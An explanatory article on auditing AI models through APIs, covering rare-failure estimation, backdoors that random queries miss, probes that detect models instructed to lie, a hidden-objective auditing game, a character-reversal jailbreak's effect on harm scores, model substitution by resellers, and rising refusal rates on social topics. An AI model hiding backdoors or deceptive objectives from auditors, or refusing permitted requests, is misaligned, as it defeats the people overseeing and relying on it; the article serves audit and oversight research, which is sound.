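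In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers could compute the probability of a chosen harmful reply directly, whereas an outsider whose API returns only text would have to estimate it for each prompt from many samples.

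*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu's alternative searches the space of the model's activations, which an API doesn't return, and they have tried it only on very small models.

### Is querying enough?

Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum, partly because an auditor can't tell from the training data, or even the training code, how the finished model treats customers. Two developers can train on the same data and end up with models that behave differently. The auditor therefore needs access to the trained model, and the weakest useful form of access is the ability to send it queries.

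They also propose turning replies into a verdict with a hypothesis test. The auditor defines compliance as a condition on the model, presumes either compliance or non-compliance, and gives up that presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the bank's chatbot complies if it makes a forbidden promise in at most one reply in 1,000, and the auditor sends 3,000 queries and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption. An auditor who presumes compliance needs at least seven failures to find against the bank. An auditor who presumes non-compliance can clear the bank only if there are no failures, which is the 3/n rule again. With one to six failures, the evidence is too weak to reject either presumption, so the side that bears the burden of proof loses.

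A regulator therefore has to choose the presumption before the audit. New York City's law on hiring software requires bias audits to be statistically significant but does not specify a presumption. Cen and Alur point out that if the law presumes compliance, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible. They also warn about testing many claims at once. An auditor who tests 20 independent claims about a fully compliant model at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

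Casper and colleagues object that querying misses the failures that matter most. One example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the input that switches a model to different behaviour. If the trigger is a phrase that no customer would type by accident, it has practically no effect on the average failure rate, so a random sample of queries will estimate that rate correctly but miss the backdoor. An auditor with the model's weights can search more efficiently than by guessing, because they can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output. An auditor with only API access can get some of this benefit by developing attacks on open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

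Their second objection is that API queries may not reveal why a model gave an answer. An auditor can change one detail of a prompt and compare the replies, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that explanations built this way often fail to identify what drove a decision. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, since its account may not match the process that produced the answer. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Through an API, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't seem to pander, but with access to the activations, the auditor can test whether it represents the user's politics at all. If no classifier can read the user's politics from the activations, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to them.

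Much of the disagreement is about which question the auditor wants to answer. Casper and colleagues are right that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing without further assumptions, and the 3/n limit depends on one. If the auditor samples real conversations, that assumption is reasonable for a bank that has to report how often customers get a wrong answer, but not for finding a trigger that somebody planted deliberately. White-box methods are also limited, and Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to thoroughly analyze a large model's internal workings.

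### Three experiments on access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) have since tested this experimentally. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could use, how many queries it had, and how large the probe was, which they used as a measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds.

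| | Fairness | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Does the reported answer belong to this query or to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, token probabilities, activations at six depths |
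| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | At least 100 and at most 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

A hidden layer is an intermediate stage of a network's calculation. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates two classes, such as lies and honest replies. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

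AUROC does not depend on how common lies are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies will flag 90 lies and about 5,000 honest replies in every 100,000 replies.

**Fairness.** Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data to make yes-or-no predictions from five numbers, one of which marks group membership. They rewarded or penalised unequal treatment so that the gap between groups varied across classifiers. The probe had to estimate this gap for classifiers that were not in its training set. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

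We would expect this from the sampling formula. The gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups, and an auditor can already observe those predictions. If they are split about evenly, the plain difference has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group and 0.7 points with 10,000. Goyal and colleagues computed the "true" gap for each classifier from its predictions on 10,000 inputs, and an auditor with an API and enough queries could do the same.

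**Falsified answers.** Here the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to spot by choosing a similar input with the opposite prediction and about the same confidence. When the probe could use only the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added another 0.05.

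The failure at the lowest level is real, but it doesn't apply directly to chatbots. A yes-or-no prediction reveals almost nothing about the input behind it, whereas an auditor who asked about overdrafts and received a paragraph about mortgages would easily notice the mismatch. A provider that wanted to deceive an auditor would presumably send a more plausible reply.

Lie detection was the only task that used language models. Goyal and colleagues took conversations from Liars' Bench, a public collection, in which a user asks whether a statement is true and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it would otherwise have got right. The probe received the question and the reply without the system prompt, and was tested on statements that had not appeared in its training.

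Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, which is roughly an API auditor's position, probes reached 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 on only 100 conversations and 0.98 on 3,000. Extra computing power made little difference. Results varied widely between models. Probes that had only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

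Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on new kinds of lies, in which a model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose, changed its answer under similar pressure, or misdescribed itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For answers changed under pressure, it was about 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. More training conversations often made these results slightly worse. A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, and most of the new cases had no such instruction.

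So white-box access had a clear advantage for the kinds of lies the probes were trained on, but its advantage for other kinds was much less certain. This makes it hard to base access rules on such experiments, because an auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect. The probes were also small, and a better method might extract more information from either the text or the activations.

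### What an API can settle

An API is well suited to questions about frequency. An auditor can measure how often the bank's model quotes a wrong fee, whether it treats two groups of customers differently on average, and whether one version makes fewer mistakes than another. Comparisons need larger samples than people tend to expect. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

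Querying can also prove that a failure is possible. If the auditor gets the chatbot to promise a refund and can reproduce the result, the bank can no longer say that this never happens, however unusual the prompt was. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that when a sample contains no harmful reply, the lower limit on the failure rate is zero, so the auditor can't tell a model that never fails from one that fails too rarely to show up in the sample.

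An auditor usually needs more than queries to answer questions about causes, hidden triggers and dormant abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge may still be in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. Casper and colleagues therefore count fine-tuning among an auditor's tools, and some APIs offer it. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that a model had acquired in training. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team with only an API did not.

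## Does the API serve the model it names?

An auditor's measurements through an API describe the named model only if the host actually runs that model, and a single reply rarely reveals a substitute. Auditors therefore use statistical tests, some of which cost less than a dollar per endpoint. These tests are good at detecting an unrelated substitute, but they are much weaker when the substitute is closely related to the named model or when the host uses it for only a few percent of requests.

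Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The provider advertises a model with distribution P, and the endpoint draws each reply y from a distribution Q. The auditor picks prompts x from some distribution π and sees only text. The null hypothesis is that Q(y|x) = P(y|x) for every prompt that π can produce, and the alternative is that the two differ for at least one of them. The auditor also needs genuine replies from P, which they can get by running the weights or querying a host they trust.

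A host may use the substitute only some of the time. If it sends a share ρ of requests to a model with distribution R, then

Q(y|x) = (1 − ρ) × P(y|x) + ρ × R(y|x)

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls ρ = 1 "substitution" and any smaller value "dilution". A host that dilutes by 10% saves only a tenth of the difference in running costs between the two models, but nine in ten customers still get the named model.

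### Which differences are legitimate?

Cai and colleagues list four substitutes a host might run for the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. The obvious motive is to save money, but a host may also reroute requests because the named model is overloaded. Gao and colleagues add to this list watermarks, which bias word choice so that the host can later recognise its own output, and sampling settings that the host has implemented wrongly.

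Quantization means storing each weight at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 at 8 bits, so the host needs fewer chips to run the 8-bit version. A quantized copy usually behaves much like the original, but its probabilities are slightly different.

Researchers disagree about whether a quantized copy is still the same model. Gao and colleagues accept full precision or 16 bits and treat anything lower as a deviation. Cai and colleagues count 8-bit copies as substitutes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, define a model by its family and size, so they count an 8-bit or 4-bit copy as the same model. The same 8-bit endpoint can therefore fail one audit and pass another without either auditor making a mistake.

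For a customer such as the bank, it is more useful to ask whether the provider discloses the change. 蕃新聞's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells the user when this happens, and the API's response names the model that ran. The report contrasts this with OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, where quantized weights were on unless users switched them off. It adds that US rules against deceptive trade practices may apply if a provider hides a substitution deep in its documentation. Of the nine hosts Gao and colleagues examined in 2024, only two disclosed changes that affect the output. Fireworks AI reused stored replies to similar prompts, and Together.ai quantized its models.

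The substitute is not always the cheaper model. In September 2026, Jayaprakash of Reuters reported that Anthropic had accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of sending live customer conversations to Claude and using its responses as training data. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) adds that they allegedly passed the responses off as their own. If so, their customers may have received better answers than they paid for, but anyone testing Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, would partly have been testing Claude.

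### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, asks whether two collections of replies could have come from the same distribution. It has four steps.

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model. In the main simulations there were 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia. Each side supplied an average of ten replies per prompt, up to 50 tokens long.

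2. A string kernel, which is a function that scores how alike two texts are, compares replies to the same prompt. The researchers' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If words stand in for tokens, "The fee is 35 dollars" and "The fee is 30 dollars" agree at four positions out of five.

3. The auditor averages these scores and combines them into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

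 MMD = (average similarity within the trusted replies) + (average similarity within the endpoint's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the three averages are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.38, the MMD is 0.40 + 0.44 − 0.76 = 0.08. The MMD should be close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution.

4. To find out whether 0.08 could be luck, the auditor pools the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal.

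A kernel that counted only exact matches would be stricter, but it would need far more samples because two long replies are hardly ever identical. The position-by-position kernel needs fewer samples, but some pairs of different distributions have an MMD of zero under it, and the auditor could not tell such a pair apart however many replies they collected.

The power of a test is the probability that it flags an endpoint that does differ. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions of five models, but it was much weaker against 16-bit copies. It could also detect fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Among 13 different models, it distinguished almost every pair every time. The exceptions were closely related models, such as the 8-billion-parameter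 and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which it told apart 75% of the time.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Replies from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's replies were also less varied than they should have been. Given the start of a bibliographic entry, its model named the same publisher and year in all three replies the paper prints. A lower temperature would have a similar effect, so the failure doesn't show that Perplexity was running another model.

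These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models and many of the endpoints are long out of date. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the four hosts with no failures. The team disclosed the connection and did not share the results with any host before publication.

### How a host can beat the text-based tests

Cai and colleagues tried several tests against a host that wants to avoid detection. Some of the simplest hardly worked.

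A model asked what it is usually gives a family name, such as Gemma, but reliable details about its size or precision appeared less than 5% of the time. A host can also write a system prompt that tells the model to give another name. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style are better at distinguishing between unrelated models, for which earlier research reported about 98% accuracy. They were around 50% accurate, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its own quantized copy.

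Benchmarks have the same difficulty, because quantization barely changes the scores. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. A host that keeps its temperature setting secret can also blame a low score on that setting. Comparing replies word for word can wrongly suggest that a host has swapped the model. The same model should give the same reply everywhere if the software always picks the most likely token. But in 100 queries with this setting, the replies from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause this.

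Model Equality Testing held up better until the host mixed its models. Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's replies with replies from its 8-bit copy, and the test's power fell to about 5%, the rate at which it flags honest hosts. The arithmetic explains why. The MMD is a squared distance between two averages, and mixing in a share ρ of substitute replies moves the endpoint's average only a fraction ρ of the way towards the substitute. Hence

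MMD(P, Q) = ρ² × MMD(P, R)

At 20% substitution, only 4% of the signal remains, while the random noise is as large as before. At 10%, only 1% remains.

Cai and colleagues found that for smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the quantized copy. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' median power of 77.4%. Cai and colleagues judged significance by shuffling the replies, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce power compared with drawing fresh samples from the reference model. But Gao and colleagues saw the same trends with both procedures, so shuffling probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

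Token probabilities are more sensitive than text to a change in a model's weights, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available without special hardware. However, the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, and several large providers do not return token probabilities. For a provider determined to cheat, the researchers prefer trusted hardware that certifies which model ran.

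### Looking for individual odd replies

Comparing averages is a poor way to find a few substituted replies among many genuine ones. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) instead scores each reply separately and counts the outliers. The researchers published it under the name of a company, TokenRhythm Technologies.

The auditor runs the named model on their own machine and feeds it each reply from the endpoint, to see what probability the model would have given to every token. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position t, the auditor subtracts the surprisal that the model would produce on average, H, from the actual surprisal s. Adding up these differences and dividing by their standard deviation gives the score of the whole reply:

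z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal at position t. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the model gives a common word a 90% probability and a rarer word 10%. Genuine replies will contain ten of the rarer words on average, with a standard deviation of three. A reply with 20 of them has a score of (20 − 10)/3, or about 3.3.

An honest host might also produce many rare words because it runs the model at a higher temperature than the auditor expects. The second step, temperature alignment, corrects for this. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This removes the shift caused by a higher temperature, which makes every reply somewhat more surprising, but leaves most of the effect of a substitute model, which makes individual replies very surprising.

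The auditor then counts the replies that score above 3. The highest acceptable count depends on the other settings that an honest host might have chosen. Mei and colleagues generated replies from the named model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, default system prompts, penalties for repeated words and lower-precision weights. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of simulated audits of an honest host did not exceed, and took the largest of these counts as the threshold. For audits of 200 replies, the threshold was between five and eight.

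Both the alignment and the range of configurations mattered. With the temperature fixed at 1, the threshold had to be so high that the test had no power in three of the four main settings. Without the repetition penalties, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint for one model in 27% of audits, because that endpoint applies such a penalty.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, serving two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at any endpoint, and usually well below 1%. They classed the endpoints by their documentation and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting, so a host that lied convincingly about its weights would have counted as honest.

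The researchers measured power by mixing real replies from substitute models into replies from the named model. The table gives the power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. The short replies had at most 30 tokens, and the long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings.

| Named model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
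| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for such a small audit, which requires less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes on one graphics chip. The test performed poorly only with Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. When that model ran on the developer's own platform and gave long replies, the test detected it only 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a substitution rate of 25%. Yet it detected the same release from an outside host 69% of the time at the 10% rate, so how a host runs a model can matter as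 much as which model it is.

A flag also doesn't prove that the host substituted another model. One host openly adds its own system prompt to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Four-bit endpoints passed with short replies, but with long replies the test flagged some four-bit Gemma endpoints in up to about half of audits.

In the researchers' own comparison, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing had no power to detect 10% substitution. This agrees with the ρ² formula, but no outside group has repeated the comparison. A bigger limitation is that the auditor needs the named model's weights, so the test can't be used on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

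### Testing closed models against a trusted endpoint

For a closed model, an auditor can treat the developer's official API as the reference and compare a reseller's endpoint with it. Three methods from 2026 do this. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses repeated calls with chosen prompts to detect a deviation, estimate the share of requests the reseller diverts, and pick the likely substitute from a list of candidates. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* makes a statistical fingerprint of each endpoint from its replies to a fixed set of prompts. It also fingerprints likely substitutes in advance so the auditor can name the replacement.

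*AgentProv* (2026) examines a model's actions instead of its text. A model working as an agent often has to choose among tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The auditor presents the endpoint with a series of situations, records how often it picks each tool, and applies an MMD test to the choices. In the paper's experiments, the test correctly rejected all 630 pairs of different checkpoints. Those were complete replacements, so the result doesn't show how well the test would work at a substitution rate of 10%.

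All these methods assume that the official endpoint serves the model it names. If the developer quantized its own model without disclosing it, a reseller that forwarded every request to the official endpoint would still pass the audit, and the auditor would learn only that the two endpoints agree.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem when the provider cooperates. Before launch, a trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often. The add-on is active only while the model writes the short summary of its reasoning that many services show beside an answer. The auditor can count the secret words in any summary and check whether they fit the named model. But the check covers only the summary, so a provider that produces summaries and answers separately could use the named model for the summary and a cheaper one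 for the answer.

### What resellers deliver

*Real Money, Fake Models*, the largest study of resellers, found 17 "shadow" APIs and 187 academic papers that had used them, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Shadow APIs thrive where the official service is expensive or unavailable. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The trade continues. In *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, The Information reports that an occupant of a Beijing office building said six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

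The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three resellers, for 24 endpoints in total. They tested them with the fingerprinting program LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and reports which known model the replies most resemble. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one only loosely. On endpoints the researchers had built themselves, the program wrongly flagged 3% of cases in which the endpoint served the model it named. At that rate, they would expect fewer than one false mismatch if all 24 endpoints served the models they named.

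The mismatches varied in seriousness. Two resellers' "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the full official price for it. But one reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. These customers may have got a better model than they ordered, though a researcher who published results from it would still have attributed them to the wrong model.

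The study distinguishes three findings. *Different behaviour* means that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official results, whatever the reason. The researchers report *evidence of substitution* only if the fingerprint matches a specific other model. They call it a *deceptive model claim* if the reseller also sells the endpoint under a name that the fingerprint contradicts. Even then, they don't conclude that the reseller intended to deceive anyone.

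An endpoint can pass an identity check and still perform much worse than the official API. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check, but each scored only about 37% on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, compared with 83.82% for the official API. The researchers suspect that the resellers were serving the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, but they could not confirm this.

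A different model can also score almost the same as the one the API names on some tests. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a cheaper open model. Tested directly, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. Only a harder mathematics test clearly separated them, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%. A bank that checked its supplier with a few medium-difficulty questions would probably not have noticed the difference.

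Testing a model through a reseller can also distort safety results. On one test set, an attack that hides a harmful request by reversing its characters produced a harmfulness score of 0.90 with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.67 with the resellers' versions. A researcher who used a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was.

### Checks by the models' own developers

Developers who publish their weights have a reason to check the companies that host them, since users tend to blame the model for a host's mistakes. The clearest example is Moonshot, whose latest tool for this is the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, describes the tool and what led to it. Users had complained about strange benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong sampling settings, so it fixed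 the temperature at 1.0 in its own API's reasoning mode. It then found that many outside hosts performed differently from the official API on a public benchmark.

An earlier version of the tool concentrated on agents. It replays Moonshot's own prompts at a host and checks whether the model calls a tool when the official API does, and what the call contains, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation of a testing toolkit. Moonshot later extended it to its reasoning model, as announced in Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. The 2026 version has six parts. The first checks that the host enforces the right settings, and a host must pass it before taking the rest. The others test reading text in images, handling visual input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Long answers expose quantization and memory faults that short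 tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

A host can fail these checks even when it serves the model it names. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that when a developer ran Kimi K2's genuine weights on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the tool calls differed greatly from those of Moonshot's API. It recommends fixing this with an updated chat template, the set of rules that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Most of the tests above would have flagged this host.

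Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find such faults before customers do, and it plans a public leaderboard of their results. This should help with honest mistakes, but it is less useful against cheating, because most of the prompts are public and a host could recognise them. Moonshot also sells access to its own models, so it is grading its competitors against its own API. If Anthropic's allegation about the rerouted conversations is right, that API may not always serve Kimi.

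### When an endpoint passes

A passed test means the auditor found no difference on the prompts used and on the days tested. The choice of prompts can decide the result. *Real Money, Fake Models* also applied Model Equality Testing to the resellers, and all three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on competition mathematics but failed on a set of harmful requests. The bank should therefore test its endpoint with questions like those its customers ask, as well as with a standard set.

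The result also goes out of date. Resellers can change their suppliers without notice, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

A pass is stronger evidence against a substitution when the test has more power to detect it. In the short-reply tests of Qwen3.8-27B, a host that secretly used the previous release for 10% of requests would still pass 67% of the time, while an honest host would pass at least 96% of the time. A pass therefore reduces the odds of that fraud by a factor of only about 1.4. In the long-reply tests of Gemma, power was close to 100%, so a pass practically rules out 10% substitution by any of the three models tried.

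A host can stay below any of these limits by replacing the model only rarely. If it does so for one request in a hundred, an audit of 200 requests will contain about two substituted replies, and the threshold is at least five. On a service with 10 million replies a day, a different model would still produce 100,000 of them.

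## Can an audit of an API be repeated later?

Suppose an auditor finds that the bank's model answers 98.5% of questions correctly in March, and the bank disputes the figure in September. The auditor could resend the same questions to the same endpoint, but a different score would be hard to interpret because replies vary by chance and the AI company may have changed the system behind the endpoint. The company may also have withdrawn the model, which would make a second test impossible.

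### Why the same prompt gives different replies

Much of the variation comes from random sampling, but replies can differ even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports 80 different replies from an open Qwen model that was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

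The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and its software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at the time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed doesn't help, because it controls only the random draw.

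Rounding errors are so small that they change the reply only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model through 32,640 prediction steps, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 steps (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens were most nearly tied. Nothing changed when they repeated the one-at-a-time run. At a rate of 0.19%, a 250-token reply has a 38% chance of at least one change if the changes are independent, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of replies differed between the two batch sizes.

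Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the effect can disappear at some text lengths. Batching made no difference with texts of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16 it shifted the model's scores at more than half of the steps. An auditor who tried only one length could wrongly conclude that an endpoint always gives the same reply.

These differences can affect test scores as well as wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. An auditor should therefore expect to reproduce a rate, within a margin of error, and should not treat a reply's failure to reappear as a sign that somebody invented it.

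Providers could remove this obstacle by making replies exactly reproducible. When Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem and describes a newer method whose overhead depends on how much of the traffic needs it. If a provider offered auditors such a mode, a single changed reply at temperature zero would prove that the provider had altered the weights, the software or the hardware.

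### Snapshots and aliases

Some API model names include a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. These names refer to snapshots, which are versions that the provider is not supposed to change. Other names, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares tests of gpt-5-chat-latest from August and October 2025. Each test used 14 long conversations with a simulated user, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions of grandeur. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark, and 14 conversations is a small sample. But the scores of an older model, GPT-4o, hardly changed between the same two tests, so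 a difference in the testing probably doesn't explain the reversal.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changing models, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. This decline came entirely from formatting, although many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which a chat window would display neatly but which stopped the program from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%.

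*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, criticised the first version of the paper for counting the formatting as failure. It also pointed out that a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers included only primes. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", so the score fell sharply even though neither version was doing the arithmetic.

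A later version of the paper added 500 composite numbers and still reported a fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results probably differ because the newsletter left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites. Many of those are even or end in five, so a model can identify them as composite without testing any other factors.

### Watching refusals for a summer

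Each of these comparisons covered two dates. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman to repeat one test indefinitely. They chose 421 social issues, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, each fixed at one revision. Every two weeks the system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and counts a refusal if the reply contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". GPT-4.1 refused most often, at 3.9%, and GPT-5 least, at 1.2%. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China.

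Some refusal rates changed without any announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against the distribution of abortion medication. The timing doesn't prove anything about OpenAI's motives. The samples were also small, with at most about ten pages per topic, and the rise on abortion came from two pages.

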